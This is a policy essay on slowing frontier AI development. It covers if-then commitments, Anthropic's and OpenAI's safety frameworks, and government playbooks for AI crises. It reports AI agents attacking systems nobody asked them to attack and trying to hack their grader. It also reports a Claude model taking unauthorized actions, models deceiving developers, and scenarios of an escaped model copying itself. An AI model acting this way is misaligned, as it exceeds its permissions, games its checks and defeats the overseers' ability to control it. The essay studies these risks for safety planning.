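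Gardiner needs the realism condition because anyone can imagine a disaster that a precaution might cause. Experts still disagree about whether loss of control meets it, but an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has made the risk harder to dismiss. By Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, though this is still an extrapolation from the faults observed.

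So the conditions support short delays to the most capable models, particularly if rivals delay too. They give much less support to a permanent ban in one country.

### Pacing in 2026

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to help create that option. They warned that automated research might speed AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, added that people should build the tools for pacing "before we need them." Even the weak version of precaution easily justifies this request, since developing the tools means giving up little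 compared with using them.

In September, Amodei asked companies to slow down. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. He had previously thought that much stronger action should wait for better evidence of imminent danger. He changed his mind partly in response to evidence, although the harm he feared had still not occurred.

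He also wrote that the calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense." The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He thinks that if pacing now gained an extra year or two, researchers could use it to make AI much safer. This argument is good for alignment research but less convincing for security and regulation, which people could have begun improving in 2023 without waiting for better models.

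*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on recursive self-improvement and a way to pace development. To limit self-improvement, Amodei would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. He still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable," because he believes that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise about safety, though it has dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

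Anthropic has taken smaller steps itself. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable models. It has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft.

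The November delay is a clearer case of precaution than Anthropic's earlier pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorized actions. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the November delay.

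In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates how much time these measures would gain. The estimates come from a model of AI progress and are very uncertain. For the legal wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

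| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Median delay in Lifland's model |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal for legislation | About 2 months before AI research is fully automatic; 3.5 to 5 months before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Anthropic has promised to try it | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones, if Anthropic keeps it up |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Under way, from November to January | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |

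The last figure is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is paused, although Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The estimate and Amodei's description could both be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that gives everyone else only a few more days to prepare. Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also asked whether Anthropic had reached a point where it would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, though one reader thought an employee would probably expose a fake delay.

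Waiting periods also give evaluators time to gather evidence. They can examine a new model during a 60-day wait, whereas a ban on training it would leave them nothing to examine. In his account of precaution, the economist Alan Randall would accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence.

### Capture, rivals and who sets the pace

Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis joined the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX in endorsing the September essay. David Sacks suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The AI Daily Brief had already found merit in a similar criticism of the July letter, that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

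Anthropic's delay answers part of that dare. The November proposals also contain terms that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to request. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he rejects shielding companies from lawsuits because they obeyed an AI law (both passages are quoted with approval in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Still, Anthropic would gain from a rule requiring its competitors to do what it already does.

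Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would restrain anyone. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's staff but earn a fraction of their salaries may eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. The November proposals partly answer this objection, since the law would require access at every frontier company and let the government block a dangerous model. The proposals do not specify who would pay the evaluators.

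OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments should decide the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone." The July letter and the November essay also call for government action. Few people in this debate, therefore, openly defend letting companies set the pace. The practical question is what companies should do until governments act.

Rivals pose a more serious problem. Berkowitz saw no comparable change in attitude in China, and Amodei admits that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He hopes to gain a year or two, so slowing down at home probably can't provide all of it. He would make up the difference with export controls, which could extend the lead, and with international coordination.

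Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same race. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead could last. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is much less than an agreement on the pace of AI research.

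### Promises nobody made in 2020

Some advocates of a pause argue that the time for debate has already passed. If asked in 2020 when AI companies should stop and work out safeguards, many people might have said they should stop if a model deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things, or come close. The advocates conclude that companies should act as if they had promised to stop at that point, and pause until safety researchers agree on what to do. They think a company should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it hasn't clearly crossed the line.

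The argument is right that people can get used to behaviour they would once have found alarming, and be tempted to raise the threshold for alarm each time a model reaches it. Amodei's explanation of why a pause made little sense in 2023 adds some support. One reason he gave was that models could not deceive or attack, which is no longer true.

But hindsight makes the argument look stronger than it is. Nobody can know what companies would have promised in 2020, and anyone writing that promise now already knows what models went on to do. They can easily include deception and leave out other signs that would have sounded frightening in 2020 but turned out to be minor. People in 2020 might also have imagined deception in a system powerful enough to do great damage, whereas researchers have been able to study much of it in weaker models under controlled conditions. Deception in those models is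 worrying, but it is also the kind of early evidence that people in 2020 would have wanted.

A fairer test would use conditions that people wrote down before they knew the results, including those that models have not met. An imagined promise can still help in an argument with someone who dismisses the latest warning sign. That person should be able to say what a model would have to do next to change their mind.

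## The case for if-then commitments

A company can make an if-then commitment before it knows what its next model will do. Suppose one of its engineers expects that within a year AI will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another thinks this is decades away, if it ever happens. They won't agree on whether to slow down now. But they may well agree that if a model gains this ability, the company should not release it until novices can't use it that way, and the company can promise that now.

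In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), Christopher Painter, the policy director of METR, argues that people who consider the dangers distant or imaginary should have little objection to if-then commitments. If they are right, the company never has to act, and if they are wrong, it already has a plan. The bargain is slightly worse for sceptics than that, because the company pays for the tests even if the danger never comes, and a cautious test may trigger the commitment too early. The two engineers may also disagree about what counts as having the ability, in which case they will have much the same argument when they choose the test.

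Still, to agree on an if-then commitment, people who want evidence first have to say which evidence would be enough, and people who favour precaution have to say what can go ahead in the meantime. Without a commitment, both can leave these questions open.

Painter also reports that these policies change what companies do long before any trigger appears. Managers tend to see the team that builds models as the source of new products, and security as nice to have. Once the company has promised not to proceed without certain safeguards, unfinished security work can delay the next model, so managers hire more people for it. Anthropic has described the same effect on its own hiring. Painter and Anthropic both have an interest in the policies looking useful, but the mechanism is plausible.

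### From company policies to a general proposal

In early 2023, METR worked out the basic request, with advice from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others, that developers name the capabilities they were not yet prepared to handle safely. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the first version set required safeguards for each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That autumn, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described much the same practice for the whole industry.

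OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Google's first version listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but left the company to match them case by case. Sixteen companies then promised to write their own frameworks, and by February 2025 the number had grown to about 20.

In September 2024, Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the general case in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024). He took the term "if-then commitments" from another paper and presented the idea as one that regulators as well as companies could use. Karnofsky was not a neutral observer, since he had helped METR develop the idea and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it. He also disclosed that he is married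 to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies would find a promise that applies only after a trigger easier to accept than an immediate ban, so where he puts the trigger and what happens after it deserve close attention.

### An AI model that advises on weapons

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace a human expert on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines someone who has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise or experience in the field. The trigger is a model that can advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. Karnofsky calls a capability threshold of this kind a tripwire.

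The numbers are only illustrations, but the threshold for the response depends heavily on them. If the person had $5 million, or if a 1 percent chance were enough, a much weaker model would trigger it.

The ideal experiment would have such people try to make and release the weapon, some with the model and some without. Since nobody can run it, Karnofsky describes substitutes. Participants could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in, as in the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues. Or a human expert could play the part of a future model and advise novices over a chat program. This would show where novices get stuck, though it would not measure any actual model. Researchers could also turn the conversations into quick automated tests. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

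Any of these tests can mislead. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, so Karnofsky wants experienced people to spend time getting its best performance. A model may also pass because it memorized similar questions during training.

Easy test questions become less useful as models learn to answer them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore suggests that developers also design a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test they could actually run. If the danger is that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task that is just as difficult. A model that passed might still be unable to help a real attacker, but developers would have no practical test left that could show this. Karnofsky thinks they should then treat the danger as a strong possibility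 and act.

He also recommends a buffer, so that the response begins when a model is near the threshold. Anthropic's first policy specified the size of this buffer. The company planned to test its models each time their effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger a response about sixfold below the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of triggering a response at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number.

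A developer can get a similar margin by acting on doubt. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It did not conclude until September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached the level.

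In Karnofsky's example, the developer must meet two requirements once a model has the dangerous capability. It may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A red team, a group that deliberately attacks the safeguards, can check the first requirement by trying to extract the advice. For the second, the research organization RAND has published guidelines on the security needed against different kinds of thief.

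A developer that can't meet these requirements should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky notes that this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, because a company that finishes training the model would have nowhere safe to keep it. The same reasoning counts against publishing the weights of such a model, but he doesn't settle that question because open models also have large benefits.

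### The parts of a complete commitment

An if-then commitment needs more than a trigger and a response. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies also cover when to test, who oversees the process and how the policy may change. A complete commitment states the trigger, how to measure it and who does so. It also states the response, the deadline for it and who verifies that it happened. Finally, it needs a review date and, if the developer wants a way out, an escape clause with limits on its use.

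A company could promise very little or a great deal about the same danger, as these two invented versions of Karnofsky's example show.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model poses a significant biological risk | With the model, more than 10 percent of novices with $50,000 and six months could make a catastrophic weapon, and clearly more than without it |
| Measurement | Appropriate tests | A published laboratory study with harmless stand-ins and the filters switched off; an unclear result counts as reaching the trigger |
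| Who measures | The developer | The developer and an outside team with the same access |
| Response | Suitable safeguards | No release until a red team fails to extract the advice; weights secured against terrorist groups; no training of more capable models until both are done |
| Deadline | As soon as practicable | Weights secured before training ends; filters working before release |
| Who verifies | Nobody named | An auditor who publishes the findings and whom the developer can't dismiss |
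| Escape clause | The developer may change the policy at any time | Only if a rival is going ahead with a comparably dangerous model, and only after a public warning and a request for government action |
| Review date | From time to time | Every six months; changes don't apply to a model already in testing |

Under the weak promise, a company would decide for itself which risks were significant and which safeguards were suitable, so nothing it did could break the promise. If it broke the strong promise, outsiders would be able to tell.

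The comparison with unaided novices matters because, without a control group, a low trigger could go off even when there is no sign that AI helped. This could have happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where slightly more people finished the core tasks without AI than with it. Such trials can also be inconclusive, so a developer that waited for a clear result might wait through several generations of models. The strong version settles this in advance by treating doubt as a reason to respond, which will cause some false alarms.

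Its escape clause follows wording that METR suggested and Karnofsky quotes. A developer could continue if it had exhausted other ways of reducing the risk and had strong reason to think that others were building comparably dangerous models. It would not use the clause lightly, because it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and work with governments to limit every developer, including itself.

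The strong version can also be wrong in more ways. If the test is poor or the list of safeguards is outdated, the company has promised to do something useless. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid," a fair objection to any commitment without a review date.

### What publishing a commitment adds

Medical researchers are similarly tempted to change a trial's main outcome after seeing the results, so they enter it in a public register before the trial starts. If a heart drug fails to prevent deaths but the researchers announce that it reduced headaches, anyone can look up the entry and see that they set out to study deaths, not headaches.

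A company that publishes the threshold in its if-then commitment can still change it later, but has to do so in the open. If the threshold were private, the company could raise it after a worrying test without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic publishes its past policies along with marked-up copies that show what changed.

The changelog shows how useful such a record can be. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help would have required stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company changed the policy so that this ability would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, explaining that the capability at that level did not justify the safeguards. On May 14, 2025, it stopped requiring its stronger security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected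 the risk. It released Claude Opus 4 under that standard the same month.

In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, which a model can cross by causing a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. These explanations may all be sound, just as researchers sometimes have good reasons to amend a trial. But because Anthropic dated the changes, critics can ask whether it would have made them if no model had been close to the threshold.

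The analogy is imperfect because someone other than the researchers runs a medical register, whereas developers publish policies on their own websites. Publishing a policy also doesn't stop a company from writing a vague threshold into it.

### Choosing a trigger

Karnofsky would set triggers only for capabilities that meet three conditions. The capability should have a plausible way to cause great damage, which he puts at a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of losses above $100 billion. It should also be one that might appear fairly soon. And the safeguards should be difficult or slow to prepare, since a company can adopt quick, easy ones straight away without a trigger. Fraud might fail the damage condition, because banks would probably strengthen their defences after the first cases and so limit the losses.

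Karnofsky proposed six candidates: helping novices make weapons, helping states develop more advanced ones, raising a state's general skill at cyberattacks, finding software flaws much faster, making persuasion much cheaper, and automating AI research. He thought the case for large-scale damage was probably weaker for the cyber candidates than for some others. Yet cybersecurity was the first area in which OpenAI judged a model to have reached its Critical level.

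Capability triggers let a developer respond before anyone uses the model to do harm, but they depend on tests. In early 2025, Painter found it increasingly hard to design tasks that models would fail. He suggested that companies might need triggers based on how people use models, or on reports of incidents.

An incident is harder to dismiss than a test score because something has gone wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including work on Astra, while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and the evidence about Astra's abilities as signs of growing risk. With an incident trigger, a developer would commit to such a response beforehand. OpenAI has adopted one on a small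 scale, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false positive, the company halts the process that set it off. Incident triggers work for dangers that start small, but not if the first incident is already catastrophic.

Computing power is much easier to measure, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But it is a poor guide to what a model can do, particularly as better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power. Some laws define which models they cover by computing power, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal compliance, relies on compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not. Computing power is more useful for deciding when to test, and OpenAI's first framework called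 for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

Forecasts give the longest warning. Under that same early framework, OpenAI would have tightened security if it expected a model to reach the High level. But forecasts can change quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite surveys in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year. They would use forecasts to plan for several possible futures and tie reassessment to observable events, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

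A company can combine these triggers. It could use computing power to decide when to test a model, use the test result to decide what to do next, and treat any serious incident as a sign that the tests missed something.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI fill in the parts

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) differ most in what happens after the trigger. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains OpenAI's two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open up new ones.

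| Part | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 and later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons; AI that could sabotage high-stakes work; automated research | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
| Measurement | No fixed set of tests; a risk report every three to six months | Capability tests and expert judgment |
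| Who measures and decides | Staff assess; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Staff assess; an internal advisory group recommends; company leaders decide |
| Response | Maintain current safeguards against weapons; delay highly capable models only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards at High; at Critical, a halt until safeguards meet the required standard |
| Deadline | Weapons safeguards already apply; a public roadmap sets goals for other work | Before release at High; during development at Critical |
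| Who verifies | Outside review of some risk reports; a roughly yearly outside check on procedure | A board committee; OpenAI also promised outside tests of Astra |
| Escape clause | No promise to delay in a close race with less careful rivals | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Review date | None fixed; five versions from February to July 2026 | New version in preparation in August 2026 |

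The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was closer to Karnofsky's example. It allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was well below the relevant threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

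Anthropic now promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has a clear lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither condition is met if a single careless rival is close behind. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise might not cover the most likely case. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, which leaves the decision to the company when the time comes.

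OpenAI's commitment to halt at the Critical level is firmer as written. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, objected that the framework did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still revising its rules when Astra approached that level. It had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) run and had not announced when the run would resume.

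OpenAI's escape clause (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*) is also easier to use than METR's. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but it would not have to declare its own work unsafe.

Both companies are moving away from fixed tests matched to fixed safeguards. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An argument can include evidence that nobody anticipated when writing the policy. But an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a test score, so the choice of reviewer matters much more. Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that can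 automate AI research and omits important information from the public version, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

Common thresholds would reduce the need for escape clauses. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal to make every developer show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each agreed limit. OpenAI has not specified the first limit or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

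### The limits Karnofsky accepts

Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments work best where a few discrete catastrophes are possible and people can prevent them by preparing. If harm builds up through many small incidents, a trigger may never clearly appear, and he thinks it may be better to watch for the problem and react.

A company also cannot set a trigger for a risk that nobody has imagined. Some safeguards would still help, such as strong security for a model's weights, which is useful against many kinds of misuse. But a company that prepares carefully for biological weapons may still miss the danger that turns out to matter most. Karnofsky also concedes that tests will probably never rule out a dangerous capability completely, so people who believe that catastrophe is close will find any practical threshold too lax.

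His greatest reservation was about voluntary promises. He did not expect them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he warned that if only responsible developers kept them, irresponsible ones would gain an advantage. He saw the early policies as experiments that regulators could learn from, perhaps enough to begin writing binding rules about two years later. He thought those rules should be stricter than any that developers would choose for themselves.

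## The case for contingency playbooks

A developer that keeps an if-then commitment can hold back its own model, but it can't cut off a copy that has escaped to someone else's computers, warn every hospital or negotiate with China. Governments would have to do those things, and officials may lose days if they start looking for the right agency and the right law only once a crisis has begun. Supporters of contingency playbooks want governments to settle who would act, and under what law, for many kinds of crisis beforehand, without having to agree on which is most likely.

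Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, doubt that the US government can deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task) mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that the September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. An AI crisis could likewise force a president who thinks AI is overrated to respond.

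### The forecasting record

AI forecasts are not reliable enough for a government to prepare only for what experts consider most likely. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were faster than most, but several were still much too slow.

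| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
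| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Other forecasts were more accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI, a research group, found that median forecasts of 2025 scores were close on several tests, including FrontierMath. The clear miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

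Forecasters have underestimated how soon AI would reach high test scores, but in at least one case they overestimated what those scores would mean in practice. Specialists and superforecasters in the 2025 laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI's help. Planners therefore can't correct for forecasting errors just by expecting everything sooner. None of Todd's examples measures harm, either. The record is a good reason to distrust a ranking of AI dangers by likelihood, but it isn't a basis for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

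### Planning without probabilities

Planners face deep uncertainty when they don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the results. Officials usually predict risks and then act, ranking threats by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that this approach fails for AI. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as any that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. An unprecedented AI disaster could easily fall outside one of those limits.

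Decision making under deep uncertainty starts with finding preparations that would work acceptably across many futures. Suppose a government can afford only one of two plans and scores them from 0 to 100. A plan designed for an AI-assisted biological attack scores 90 if that happens and 10 in any other AI crisis. A general plan scores 60 in every crisis. The specialized plan has the higher average only if the chance that the crisis will be a biological attack is more than 62.5 percent. Officials who disagree widely about that chance may still agree that it is below 62.5 percent.

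This differs from maximin, which compares plans only by their worst results. If the general plan scored just 12 in every crisis, a planner using maximin would still choose it because the specialized plan could score 10. A planner looking for robustness probably would not, because the specialized plan would be better on average if there were even a 3 percent chance that the crisis would be a biological attack.

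Planners also revise their choices as they learn, ideally at signposts they agreed on beforehand. Defence planners, bank supervisors and Dutch flood engineers already use similar methods.

### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues turn the idea into a three-step procedure. They begin with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. Within each class they choose three axes, each with two values, which gives eight combinations. For biology, the axes are whether anyone intends the harm, whether the user is authorized to use the AI in that way, and whether few or many people have access to it. One combination might be an authorized scientist who causes an accident with a closely held model, and another a terrorist using a model that anyone can download.

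The team looks for a scenario to fit each combination, however unlikely, and picks the most severe if several fit. Choosing the axes in advance makes the planners' bias visible, though it doesn't remove it. In the 2000s, American emergency planners worked from 15 national scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and their list of needed capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism.

Next, raters judge which capabilities a government would need. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". For example, if an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, raters consider whether the government should be able to cut those computers off. They answer three yes-or-no questions, which Mengesha and colleagues call gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and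 whether the response would fail without it.

Raters then score the response on two three-point scales, writing down their reasons before giving each score. Effectiveness (E) runs from 1 (no better than doing nothing) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis). Externalities (X) covers the harm done by the response itself, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger).

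For the escaped model, they might decide that the cut-off is needed, has no substitute and can't be improvised. They might give it a 3 for effectiveness and a 2 for externalities, since other customers would lose service. A government can then apply whichever decision rule matches its priorities, without redoing the ratings.

| Decision rule | The capability counts in a scenario if | Cutting off the escaped model |
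|---|---|---|
| No regret | It is needed, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2 | Counts |
| Decisive only | E is 3 and X is at most 2 | Counts |
| Do no harm | E is at least 2 and X is 1 | Does not count |
| Load-bearing | The response fails without it and E is at least 2 | Counts |
| Worst case | As for load-bearing, in a scenario that threatens human survival | Counts only if the escape is that serious |

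A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it counts. In the pilot, most rules produced similar rankings, with mobilizing institutions and joint international action near the top. If further work confirmed this, a government could begin with those two before deciding how cautious to be.

Four of the five rules accept any capability that is at least partly effective, which helps explain their agreement. When the remaining rule required a decisive effect, mobilizing institutions fell to 4 percent of scenarios, and containing a deployed model had the largest share, at 32 percent. The rules agree on coordination, which helps a little in almost every scenario, but differ on the more contentious power to shut systems down.

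The evidence is also very thin. The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Completing the grid would require several experts to judge each of the 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario (65 × 28). Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative, and concede that giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral, because capabilities that work against cyberattacks rank higher when the library contains more cyberattack scenarios.

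The raters thought a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities before a crisis. If larger studies confirm this, it strengthens the case for preparing early. The gap between what a crisis would demand and what officials could improvise was widest for loss of control (62 percent) and narrowest for cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing agencies could do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had built only the cheap, popular ones might still fail.

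### What goes into a playbook

A playbook for the escaped model would start with detection, because response capabilities are of little use until someone knows when to use them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs. Detection depends largely on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, which outsiders seldom check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including deception and scheming, in which a system pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.

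The next part of a playbook covers escalation, including who has to tell whom, how fast, and what turns an incident into an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response to loss of control. Some laws do set reporting deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 hours in California when people face imminent death or serious injury, and 72 hours under New York's law. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Software can copy itself much faster than that, so a playbook would need a quicker route for the worst cases.

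Whoever receives the report needs the authority to act on it. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, which costs almost nothing. They note that the British government has not named a body to work out what capabilities its departments need for AI.

To contain an AI system, officials might isolate a data centre or order a cloud company to close accounts. Somani and colleagues warn that this may fail if the system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Containment can also do great damage, so hospitals and power companies need backups that let officials shut down a network without cutting off care or electricity. The communication plan covers what to tell the public and allies, and which channels to use if the usual ones are unsafe. Recovery includes restoring services, deciding who may lift the restrictions and on what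 evidence, and reviewing what went wrong.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI threat, including loss of control. It draws on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, where experts plan for threats whose nature and timing they don't know.

China has gone further in placing AI within a general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

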